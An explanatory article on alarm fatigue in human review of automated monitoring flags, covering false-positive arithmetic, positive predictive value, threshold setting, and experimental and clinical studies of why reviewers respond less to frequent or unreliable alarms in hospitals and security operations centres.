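# Alarm fatigue and task-switching in human review of automated monitoring flags

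## What is a monitoring flag, and why are most flags false?

A monitoring flag is a signal from an automated system that a person should look at something. Bedside monitors in hospitals raise flags about heart rates and oxygen levels. Control rooms receive flags from pumps and valves, security centres from computer networks, and AI companies from programs that screen what their models and users write. The words "alert", "alarm" and "flag" overlap in ordinary use, but "alarm" suits a signal that interrupts and "flag" suits one that waits in a queue. The reviewer is the person who decides whether to act on the signal, such as a nurse, controller or analyst.

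Most flags lead to nothing. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care units require action. In computer security, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to a real attack. Reviewers who face so many false flags may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. They may also lose time and accuracy when they switch between different kinds of alerts. Poor engineering partly explains why so many flags are wrong, but much of the reason is arithmetic.

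### From sensor to reviewer

A pulse oximeter clips onto a patient's finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. The monitor compares each reading with a limit, say 90%. A reading below the limit creates what clinical engineers call an alarm condition, and the monitor sounds an alarm signal to convey it. The limit can be an algorithmic rule instead of a number. Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that a reading that breaks the limit may still be within the normal physiological range. A nurse who hears the signal looks at the patient, then gives oxygen, reseats the clip, silences the alarm or carries on with other work.

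The signal also carries a priority. Under the international standard for hospital alarm systems, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), a high-priority alarm implies that the nurse will interrupt what she is doing, a medium-priority alarm that she will re-plan her current work, and a low-priority alarm only that she will take it into account later.

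A security flag goes through more steps before anyone sees it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, where analysts monitor an organisation's networks. Detection tools raise an alert when traffic matches a signature, a stored pattern typical of some attack. A central program then combines these alerts with system logs and background facts about the network, and rules that the analysts have written determine which combinations become an alarm. The analyst who receives the alarm relies heavily on her knowledge of the organisation to check it. One interviewee's team investigated a surge of unfamiliar traffic that came from a new security tool, which somebody had installed without telling them.

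### False alarms, benign triggers and real problems

People usually call a flag that leads nowhere a "false positive", but the term covers at least two different things. The analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues distinguished false alarms, which go off without any security event, from benign triggers, which correctly detect something that the organisation has a legitimate reason to tolerate. One interviewee gave the example of outdated versions of Java. The tool correctly identifies a vulnerable version, but many companies run a great many of them, so the alarms arrive in large numbers. One lead analyst estimated the share of false positives at 99%, and Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most of those alarms were benign triggers.

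A more accurate detector would remove false alarms, but it would still flag old Java versions, because the machines do run them. Removing those flags requires knowing which machines in the organisation must run old software and who has accepted the risk.

However, false alarms and benign triggers are not always easy to tell apart. The interviewee who gave the Java example also described a customer, apparently a furniture seller, that set off an alarm for SQL injection whenever it sold a "drop table". SQL injection is an attack that slips database commands, such as "drop table", into ordinary text. The alarm is correct, with a benign trigger, if it is taken to mean only that certain words are present, but it is false if it is taken to mean an attack. The rule was poor, but the centre could not simply switch it off because it might catch a real attack.

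Hospitals have a parallel distinction. IEC counts an alarm condition as a true positive when a valid triggering event has occurred, and a brief dip in oxygen that corrects itself would qualify. Whether the alarm is also "clinically actionable" is a further question. For that, a panel of experts would have to agree that someone must act to prevent harm, within the time that the alarm's priority implies. Several consequences of IEC's definition are easy to overlook:

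- Assessing the patient counts as an action, and so does changing a badly set alarm limit.
- A high-priority alarm is nonactionable if the response could have waited as long as a low-priority one allows. The problem may be real, but the priority is wrong.
- An alarm about something the nurse already knows is nonactionable.
- A false alarm is never actionable, even if someone ought to fix the sensor to prevent the next one.

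IEC uses "nuisance alarm signal" only for a signal whose associated harm, again as judged by a panel, exceeds the benefit of acting on it. The looser, more convenient sense covers every flag that calls for no action, whether it is false or technically correct.

The published percentage of actionable alarms depends heavily on how researchers define "actionable". Klopfenstein and colleagues needed a definition that a computer could apply to millions of stored alarms, so they count an alarm as actionable if staff responded with a treatment, such as more breathing support or a changed drug dose, within a set time. Looking at the patient or repositioning a sensor does not count. This definition is narrower than the standard. It also counts an alarm as nonactionable if the patient needed treatment but nobody responded, so a ward that ignored its alarms would appear to have an unusually large number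 of nonactionable ones.

### Where to put the threshold

Signal detection theory describes any attempt to tell real problems from harmless events when the evidence is noisy. A monitor can flag a real problem (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss), flag a harmless event (a false alarm), or leave a harmless event unflagged (a correct rejection).

Suppose that the monitor gives every event a score, with higher scores for more suspicious events. Real problems tend to score higher than harmless events, but the two sets of scores overlap. Two properties then fix how often each outcome occurs. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets lie. If both follow normal curves of equal width, the usual measure is

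d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. The criterion is the score above which the monitor raises a flag. A better sensor or a better classifier increases d′. Moving the criterion leaves d′ as it was and only trades one error for the other, so that a lower threshold brings fewer misses and more false alarms. (Medical writers often use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, which does change with the threshold.)

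The best place for the threshold depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that an event is a real problem. If correct outcomes cost nothing, raising a flag is worthwhile whenever

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If missing a cardiac arrest is a thousand times worse than sending a nurse to a healthy patient, the monitor should sound whenever the probability of an arrest is above 1 in 1,001. Nearly all events just above this threshold are harmless, so a designer who weighs the two errors correctly can still produce a monitor whose flags are mostly false.

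Commercial incentives also favor excessive flagging. Alahmadi and colleagues note that vendors of security tools compete on how many threats they detect, and some analysts complained about signatures written loosely to catch a wide range of activity. A missed attack embarrasses the vendor, but it is the customer's staff who spend time checking false alarms. Several analysts at firms that monitor other companies' networks said they passed on doubtful alarms because they feared fines or looking incompetent.

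The cost formula assigns a fixed loss to each false alarm, such as a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But if false alarms also make the reviewer less likely to act on the next real one, the loss from each is larger and grows with the number of false alarms.

### Positive predictive value

What a reviewer most needs to know about a flag is the chance that it is real. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are real problems. It depends on the monitor's hit rate, on its false positive rate (the share of harmless events that get flagged), and on the base rate, which is the share of all events that are real problems:

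PPV = (base rate × hit rate) / (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate).

A hypothetical monitor checks 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are real problems. It catches 99% of the real problems and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events. On an average day, the reviewer receives 19.8 real flags and about 1,000 false ones (0.1% of 999,980). The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are real, is therefore just under 2%.

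The same monitor looks very different where problems are more common or rarer:

| Real problems per million events | Real flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 20 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Improving the classifier may barely raise the PPV. At 20 problems per million events, catching all of them instead of 99% raises the PPV from 1.94% to 1.96%. Halving the false positive rate raises it to about 4%, and a tenfold cut raises it to about 17%. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall fiftyfold, from 0.1% to about 0.002%.

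Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer security in 2000. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in ten records. This gives the same base rate as the example above. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, he counted 100 false alarms a day instead of the example's 1,000 because he grouped the records in tens, but the PPV is the same 2%. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the PPV to 66% if the system caught every intrusion, and to 58% if it caught only 70% of them. The PPV therefore depends far more on the false positive rate than on the share of intrusions caught. Axelsson made clear that his inputs were assumptions, since figures for real intrusions were hard to find.

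The base-rate fallacy in his title is the human tendency to ignore the base rate. His example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess far higher.

A low false positive rate can still produce a very large number of false flags. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) takes a figure close to the best in the research literature, 0.37% of all items falsely flagged, and applies it to single data packets on a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day. It projects about 443,000 false flags an hour. Erbacher grants that counting whole sessions instead of packets would ease the problem, but the projection shows that a false positive rate means little unless one knows what counts as an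 event and how many events there are.

Raising the threshold is the other way to improve the PPV, but the monitor then misses more problems. If the scores in the worked example follow normal curves, the monitor has a d′ of about 5.4. A higher threshold could then make half of its flags real, with about 18 real and 18 false flags a day, but it would miss 10% of problems instead of 1%. The lower threshold catches nearly two more problems a day but adds about 980 false flags, or roughly 550 for each additional problem. That trade-off would be reasonable in some hospitals and power stations.

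A low threshold flags more of the real problems, but that advantage can disappear if the extra flags change how reviewers behave. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers act on 85% of real flags under a low threshold, when nearly all flags are false, and on 95% under a high threshold, when half are real. They would then act on 16.8 of the 20 problems under the low threshold and 17.1 under the high one, so the high threshold would protect slightly better even though it flags fewer of them. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know whether people respond less when most alarms are false, and by how much.

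### Two meanings of "false alarm rate"

In the worked example, the false positive rate is 0.1%, and 98% of flags are false (1 minus the PPV). Researchers have called both figures the "false alarm rate". Erbacher collected definitions from papers on intrusion detection and found that some researchers divided false alarms by all harmless events and others divided them by all flags. Others used the phrase for the share of real attacks that the system missed, or for an average of two error rates. At least one article compared systems on "false alarm rates" that their developers had calculated with different formulas.

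Published false alarm rates have different denominators, so readers need to check what each figure is a share of. Axelsson defines the false alarm rate as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but he also writes of a 50% false alarm rate among 100 alarms, where he must mean the share of alarms that are false. Ndichu and colleagues define their false positive rate as the share of benign alerts that the analyst wrongly judges malicious, so it measures the reviewer's errors rather than the detector's.

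### Alarm fatigue, compliance and reliance

The IEC defines alarm fatigue as a "situation wherein the presence of frequent alarm signals desensitizes an operator". According to its notes, a desensitized person may fail to perceive, recognize or act on a signal, or may respond late or inadequately. Nuisance alarms contribute to alarm fatigue, and an alarm flood, in which more signals arrive than people can properly manage, can cause it.

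This definition links alarm fatigue to frequent signals, but it describes an outcome without explaining why many alarms lead to a weak response. A nurse may no longer notice a familiar sound, may notice it and correctly judge that it is probably nothing, or may be busy with another patient. A log would show all three as a slow response, but they call for different remedies. The core definition also doesn't mention false alarms. Frequent alarms that were all genuine could satisfy it, although most writers on the subject have false or needless alarms in mind.

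Ndichu and colleagues use a different definition, in which alert fatigue in a security centre begins when any of three measures exceeds what the site tolerates: the share of alerts left uninvestigated, the analysts' false positive rate, or the drop in their accuracy over a shift. By the first measure, an understaffed centre has alert fatigue even if every analyst is fresh and attentive. A questionnaire from the Charité hospital in Berlin, which Klopfenstein and colleagues describe as the first validated measure for hospital staff, asks about the stress that alarms cause and how people cope with them, so someone could score badly on it and still answer every alarm immediately.

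Researchers who study how people use automated warnings distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not making one's own checks while it is silent. A nurse who goes to the bedside at every alarm shows high compliance, and one who never looks at the monitor between alarms shows high reliance. The same monitor can justify little compliance and a lot of reliance. In the worked example, about one flag in 50 is real, whereas only about one unflagged event in five million hides a problem. A reviewer who responds slowly to flags and checks nothing between them may therefore understand the monitor well. But on those figures, one real problem every five days raises no flag, and only someone who checks without being prompted will find it.

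## Do people respond less to alarms that are usually wrong?

In most laboratory experiments, people answer fewer alarms, or answer them more slowly, after finding that most of them are false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. The effect is large when people cannot check an alarm, and it nearly disappears when they can check one easily and are not too busy.

### Slower responses

The psychologist Breznitz reported a series of experiments on false alarms in *Cry Wolf* (1984). In one experimental set-up, three successive warnings preceded a threatened electric shock, and participants had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first warning appeared. Breznitz studied both fear and protective action and looked for ways to separate them, because a false alarm might leave people less frightened by the next warning but no less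 likely to protect themselves.

Later experiments focused on how people act on warnings. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly people respond to warnings with different positive predictive values (PPVs). Participants worked on a tracking task, which requires continuous small corrections, while occasional warnings appeared. Their bonuses and penalties depended on both how accurately they tracked and how quickly they responded to the warnings.

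In Getty and colleagues' experiment, responses were quick when the PPV was high and mostly slow when it was low. At middling-to-low values, they fell into a quick cluster and a slow one, with few in between. According to a later summary in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014), quick responses predominated at PPVs of 0.39 and above, and slow ones at 0.25, the lowest value tested. The change was closer to a switch between two ways of working than to the gradual slowing that an average response time would have suggested.

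Getty and colleagues found that their participants' strategies were close to optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer, so the slow responses were not careless. If a warning is probably false and looking away from the tracking task costs money, waiting is the better choice.

### Probability matching

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) counted how many alarms people answer at all, in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task of mental and manual skill and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also differed in urgency. Each came with a green (low), yellow (medium) or red (high) light and an airliner cockpit sound of the same urgency.

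About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. When a quarter of the alarms were true, for example, they answered about a quarter of all alarms. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

*The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, Bliss's 1993 doctoral thesis at the University of Central Florida, evidently describes the same experiment, with the same number of students, the same alarm rates and the same 90/10 split, so the two publications count as one result. The thesis also reports that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task each changed how often, how fast and how accurately the students responded. Both effects were statistically significant but modest, which gives little reason to expect that a more urgent sound would make up for an alarm usually being wrong.

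Probability matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it earns less than always choosing the better option. The scoring rule that Manzey and colleagues used makes the loss easy to calculate. Their participants gained two points for each correct decision about an alarm and lost two for each wrong one. Suppose that 30 of 100 alarms are real and that the participant has no way of telling which:

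- Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, and earns 80 points.
- Someone who matches answers 30 alarms, of which about 9 are real, and ignores 70, of which about 49 are false. That makes 58 correct decisions and 42 wrong ones, for 32 points.
- Someone who answers every alarm loses 80 points.

Each alarm that the participant ignores has a 70% chance of being the right decision, and each one she answers has a 30% chance. Every answer swaps a good bet for a bad one. More generally, if p is the PPV and q is the share of alarms answered, the expected score per alarm is

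2 × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

For any given PPV, the score is a straight line in q, so it is always highest at one end. The participant does best by ignoring every alarm when the PPV is below 0.5 and answering every alarm when it is above. At exactly 0.5, every strategy scores zero. Matching would make sense only if the participant had some clue, however weak, about which alarms were real.

### Alarms that nobody can check

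Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 students in total, covering a wider range of PPVs than the earlier work. The students ran a simulated control room in a chemical plant. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals while an automatic system inspected containers of the finished product, about six a minute. A green light marked a container as fine and a red light marked it as faulty. The students had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass.

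All five groups used the same detector, which caught 80% of the faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of the good ones. Only the share of faulty containers differed between groups, from 5% to 81%, which produced PPVs of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Before the main task, each student practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer after every wrong decision. They then saw a table of the system's true hits and errors, so they knew how far to trust it.

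In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether a red light was correct. By the second half of the session, students in the 0.1 group were answering only about 16% of alarms, while those in the 0.7 and 0.9 groups answered nearly all of them. The sharpest rise came between 0.5 and 0.7, about where the payoff calculation would put it. The published statistics imply that individual students divided as follows:

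| PPV | Students | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Mixed | Answered at least 90% of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The group averages are misleading because students used different strategies. In the group with a PPV of 0.3, five of the eleven students ignored nearly all alarms, one answered nearly all, and the other five answered 47% on average. The average for the whole group was about 30%, which looks like perfect probability matching. Students with a mixed strategy also tended to answer more alarms than matching predicts in the other groups, averaging 20% at a PPV of 0.1, 66% at 0.5 and 84% at 0.7.

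Overall, 35 of the 56 students (63%) chose all or nothing, compared with about 10% of participants in Bliss's experiment. Practice with feedback and being told the exact odds may have helped the students find the better strategy. The proportion also seems to depend on whether participants can check alarms. Manzey and colleagues describe a later review in which Bliss compared several of his own experiments at PPVs of 0.5 to 0.75. All-or-nothing responding reached 52% where participants could not check alarms, but never exceeded 12% where they could.

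Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic orders, which were worth 1.5 points each. The groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less spent less time on red lights and so completed more orders. This matters most at a PPV of 0.5, where answering an alarm earns nothing on average but still takes time. The four students in that group who ignored nearly every alarm, half of which were real, were therefore playing the game well, though doing the same in an actual plant would have been dangerous.

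### Alarms that people can check

Most reviewers can check an alarm before deciding whether to obey or ignore it. For example, a nurse can look at the patient, and an analyst can open the log. In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a button that opened a heat image of the container, which showed with certainty whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds, during which the student could not do arithmetic.

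Checking was the most common response at every PPV from 0.1 to 0.7. The researchers had expected students to check mostly at intermediate PPVs, where an alarm leaves the most doubt, and to keep ignoring alarms that were nearly always false, but the second prediction failed. Nobody in the 0.1 and 0.3 groups ignored 90% of alarms, and only two of those 32 students ignored more than half by the second block. Across all the groups, students ignored fewer alarms in the second block than in the first, so repeated false alarms did not reduce their response, at least over this short period.

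The students with the least reliable alarms responded to them correctly most often, 98% of the time in the 0.1 group compared with 82% in the 0.7 group and 87% in the 0.9 group. Students in the 0.9 group often obeyed the alarm without checking, and so sent some good containers for rework. Those in the 0.1 group could have ignored every alarm with the same 10% risk of error, but they checked nearly all of them. They evidently minded missing a fault more than reworking a good container, although the penalties were equal. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical-plant story may have made a miss seem worse, or that people find it easier to forgive an error made by following an alarm than one made by ignoring it.

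All this checking took time from the other task. In the three groups with PPVs of 0.5 or less, students completed about 61 orders per block, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Manzey and colleagues call the behaviour "over-checking", but the points suggest that this is fair only at the lowest PPV. In the 0.1 group, each block of 100 containers produced about 42 alarms, of which four were real. Catching all four instead of ignoring them was worth 16 points, while 14 fewer orders cost 21, so checking probably lost a little. In the 0.3 group, about 14 alarms per block were real, and catching them was worth more than 50 points. Checking was clearly the better strategy there, even though 70% of the alarms were false. (This comparison is rough, because the fall in orders is an average over three groups and the two experiments used different students.)

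The third experiment, with 60 students, made checking more laborious by requiring them to inspect both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. Students made slightly fewer checks, but the pattern across PPVs stayed the same, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Adding a third task had a stronger effect. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had the original eight-second check but also had to open and close valves in a fixed order to replace coolant. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, most students obeyed the alarm without checking. Checking remained the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

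The cry-wolf effect thus returned when people were busy, even though they could still check any alarm. An earlier experiment by Bliss and Dunn (2000), which Manzey and colleagues cite, also found a stronger effect under a heavier workload. The scoring again helps explain why students skipped checks that rarely found a fault. The coolant task alone earned them an average of about 88 points per block, while catching every flagged fault at a PPV of 0.1 was worth only 16.

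These results mean that whoever sets an alarm threshold cannot rely on a single figure for how much each extra false alarm reduces people's response. With the same detector and the same PPV of 0.1, most students ignored the alarms in one experiment, and most investigated nearly all of them in the next.

### Do false alarms and misses have separate effects?

The evidence so far concerns compliance with alarms. Reliance on their silence should depend on how often a problem is present when none sounds. If false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance, then with a lower threshold people will respond less to each alarm but will be able to turn their attention elsewhere when it is silent. If false alarms also reduce reliance, much of that benefit disappears because people keep checking for themselves.

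In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), Meyer raised the possibility that the two are distinct. His participants made judgements with warnings available, some of which carried no valid information. They partly adjusted to the quality of the warnings but kept responding to the useless ones throughout the experiment. Useless warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were integrated with the information being judged. This runs against a simple cry-wolf account, since people can also respond too much to an uninformative alarm.

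Several later experiments compared false alarms with misses. One by Dixon and Wickens (2006), on the control of unmanned aircraft, supported the idea that the two have separate effects. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) supported it in part. In each of two experiments in the 2007 study, twelve student pilots used a joystick to hold a cursor inside a rectangle, as a stand-in for flying. They also watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds, and an imperfect alert warned of likely conflicts.

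In the first experiment, the simple on/off alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, a lower threshold cut the misses to 4 and raised the false alarms to 16. The pilots' tracking error was about 11% smaller under the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe attribute this to pilots relying more on the alert, since fewer misses meant they could take their eyes off the traffic display. The pilots also became much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic, with a d′ of 3.38 instead of 1.89. The researchers could not fully explain this improvement.

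The evidence that compliance fell as false alarms increased is weaker than Wickens and Colcombe's summary suggests. Average response times were around nine seconds under both thresholds and did not differ significantly. Responses slowed by about a second when the tracking task was easy, and there was a marginal sign of slowing with a three-level alert that included a "maybe" signal. With the on/off alert, a separate analysis of response times suggested higher compliance under the lower threshold. But about 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were still correct, and at that PPV the students in the chemical plant answered nearly every alarm too. Wickens and Colcombe advise caution about systems with PPVs well below 0.5.

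The green lights in the chemical-plant experiments tested reliance. In the three groups with the most false alarms, between 86% and 98% of green lights were correct, and students trusted them almost completely when they had no way to check. Reliance broke down only where misses were common. In the group where 41% of green lights were correct, two of the ten students sent more than 90% of green-light containers for rework.

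Once students could check, they became much more sensitive to misses. When the share of correct green lights dropped from 98% to 93%, students went from checking almost none of the green lights to checking about 40%. Under the heavier workload of the fourth experiment, they checked only about 9% after the same drop. A busy reviewer may therefore stop looking for unflagged problems at the same time as she stops checking doubtful flags.

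Manzey and colleagues read their results as support for separate effects, but their design makes this hard to establish. They changed the PPV by changing the share of faulty containers, so the groups with the most false alarms always had the most trustworthy green lights. If false alarms weakened reliance, the scarcity of misses in those groups could have hidden the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiments to answer this question. They also cite conflicting results, including an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) in which false alarms affected both compliance and reliance. The distinction between compliance and reliance is useful for describing behaviour, but designers cannot assume that false alarms leave reliance intact.

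### Differences from real monitoring work

Nearly all of these participants were students, and the stakes were small. In the first chemical-plant experiment, the bonus was at most €8 on top of a €7 basic payment, and a missed fault was penalised no more than a needless rework. Real misses are often far worse. If the penalty for missing a fault were 34 points and the other scores stayed the same, ignoring every alarm and answering every alarm would earn the same at a PPV of 0.1. With any higher penalty, it would be better to answer them all. The first experiment may therefore exaggerate how readily a nurse would ignore an alarm that could mean a cardiac arrest.

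The experiments may also err in the other direction, by overstating how often people obey reliable alarms. As Manzey and colleagues point out, their students only had to click a button, whereas responding to a real alarm usually takes much more work. Checking an alarm in the experiments also always removed all doubt, which is unusual. An analyst who spends twenty minutes on a flag and still cannot tell whether it is real has less reason to check the next one.

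Real problems were also far more common in the laboratory than in most monitoring jobs. Even in the 0.1 group, a student saw about four true alarms in every 100 containers. At the security centre described earlier, where about 0.01% of alerts were related to an attack, an analyst reviewing 100 alerts a day would see a true one about every 100 days. None of these experiments tested a PPV anywhere near that low.

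Finally, the students learned the odds from a practice session and a printed table, while staff must usually estimate them from experience. The main part of the first chemical-plant experiment lasted less than half an hour, too short to detect a decline that develops over weeks on the job.

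## Why does response fall?

A nurse who stops responding to an alarm after a year on a ward may do so for any of several reasons.

A nurse may respond less to an alarm because she has learned that it is usually wrong. In that case, response depends on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that are correct, and an alarm that sounds constantly but is nearly always right should keep its effect. Under habituation, people react less to anything that repeats, so even a perfectly accurate alarm should lose its effect if it sounds often enough. Overload comes from other work that competes for the nurse's attention, and response should recover as soon as that work eases. Rarity affects how reviewers judge the items they examine. When few of those items are real problems, reviewers demand more evidence before calling any of them a problem, and so they dismiss some that are real.

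| Explanation | Frequent alarms, nearly all real | Occasional alarms, nearly all false | The same alarms with less other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned low validity | Response stays high | Response falls | Little change |
| Habituation | Response falls | Response stays high | Little change |
| Overload | Response falls if the alarms create too much work | Response stays high unless people are busy | Response recovers |
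| Rarity | Reviewers dismiss few real problems | Reviewers dismiss more real problems | Little change |

Several of these causes can operate at once, and only some of the resulting silence is a mistake.

### When ignoring flags is sensible

A person who has learned that most flags are false may be right to ignore them, depending on how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed problem would do.

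Suppose that checking a flag costs 5, in minutes, money or any other unit, and that missing a real problem costs 100. At a PPV of 2%, ignoring a flag carries an expected loss of 2 (2% of 100). Checking costs 5, so the flag is not worth checking. If a miss costs 1,000, the expected loss from ignoring the flag is 20, and checking is clearly better. In general, a check is worthwhile when

PPV > cost of a check / cost of a miss.

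The break-even PPV is 5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

Checking all of 1,000 flags costs 5,000 and finds 20 real problems. If each problem would cost 100 when missed, ignoring every flag costs only 2,000, which saves 3,000. An investigator who later looks into one of those problems will find a correct flag that nobody opened, but that alone does not show that the policy was wrong.

The calculation assumes that a check always reveals a real problem when there is one. If checks reveal only half of these problems, the benefit at the higher stakes falls from 20 to 10, which still exceeds 5. If they reveal fewer than a quarter, the benefit falls below 5 and checking is no longer worthwhile.

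Whether a flag is worth checking also depends on what else the reviewer could be doing. Spending ten minutes on a check matters little on a quiet night but a great deal when another patient is waiting. A sensible reviewer will therefore check fewer doubtful flags when she is busy, as the chemical-plant students did when they had a third task. This makes it harder than the table suggests to tell whether reviewers respond less because they have learned that the flags have low validity or because they are overloaded.

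Ignoring flags is a mistake if the reviewer has underestimated the PPV, which is easy to do when real problems are rare. At a PPV of 2%, a reviewer who checks 50 flags has a 36% chance of finding nothing real, and may conclude that the flags are worthless. Once she stops checking, she gets no more evidence, so she won't notice if the PPV later rises to 20%.

Treating all flags alike is also a mistake when their PPVs differ. Suppose ten of every 100 flags come from critical servers and have a PPV of 11%, while the other 90 have a PPV of 1%. The average PPV is still 2%, but if a miss costs 100, the reviewer should check the ten and ignore the 90.

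Even a correct estimate can lead to a bad policy if checking an alarm and missing one affect different people. Each check takes the reviewer's time and interrupts other work, while a miss mostly harms a patient or a customer. The calculation does not apply to someone who never noticed the alarm, because she made no decision.

People who have decided not to rely on an alert may not feel tired of it. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, a participant who considered the current alerts ineffective said, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there".

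### Workload and repetition in family clinics

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared overload and habituation as explanations for falling response in ordinary medical practice. They analysed the electronic records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of community clinics in and around New York City, from January 2010 to June 2013. The software showed these clinicians about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and about 326,000 warnings of drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders but almost none of the drug warnings. Acceptance of the drug warnings could hardly fall further, so most of the evidence comes from the reminders.

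Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30% lower with each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, meaning reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were repeats. Clinicians who had more patients or more visits in a year accepted about the same share of reminders as their colleagues.

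Ancker and colleagues take these results as support for overload, but a shortage of time per visit could produce most of the 30% drop without any loss of attention. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. If she had time to accept only a fixed number, one extra reminder would lower her acceptance rate by 24%, which is within the study's margin of error (18% to 40%).

The effect of repeated reminders also has more than one possible explanation. Ancker and colleagues attribute it to overload because dismissing uninformative alerts takes effort. However, a reminder that has already appeared for the same patient probably tells the clinician little, so the effect could also reflect learned low validity. It also fits habituation, since the clinician has seen the reminder before. Clinicians overrode 88% of later reminders when they had overridden the first, compared with 52% when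 they had accepted it, which suggests that they made a judgement and kept to it.

Some results fit none of the explanations well. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, the opposite of what the overload explanation predicts. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a hidden difference between patients, such as the number of medicines they take, accounts for this. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were.

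Ancker and colleagues tested habituation directly by following six newly introduced reminders. If habituation lowers response, response should have been highest in the first months and then declined. Only the reminder about flu vaccination for people over 65 followed that pattern, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Response to two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

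This is only weak evidence against habituation, because the typical clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, and a new message in a familiar format may not have seemed new even on its first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study with a different result. Doctors received alerts asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation could explain this decline, but so could learned low validity, if the doctors found that few of the patients were suitable.

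Other work they cite is just as divided on whether the number of alerts matters. In a randomised trial of public health messages, the odds that recipients would remember the content fell by 41% with each additional message per week. Yet an influential review of drug-safety alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

### Repeated security warnings

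Researchers can study habituation closely with computer security warnings, because they can show the same image repeatedly and measure the reaction each time. Repetition suppression is a weaker brain response to a stimulus that a person has already seen. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied this effect with security warnings in *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain.

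The decline can be very fast. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a 2021 review, describes an imaging experiment in which activity in the brain's visual areas dropped significantly the second time people saw a warning. In another study it covers, the time people spent attending to a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds over three exposures. One or two exposures are too few for people to learn that a warning is often false, so such learning is unlikely to be the cause.

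However, someone who has already read a message needs only to recognise it the next time. Two seconds may be enough for that, and the person may still do what the warning advises. A fall in attention or brain activity therefore does not necessarily mean a fall in response.

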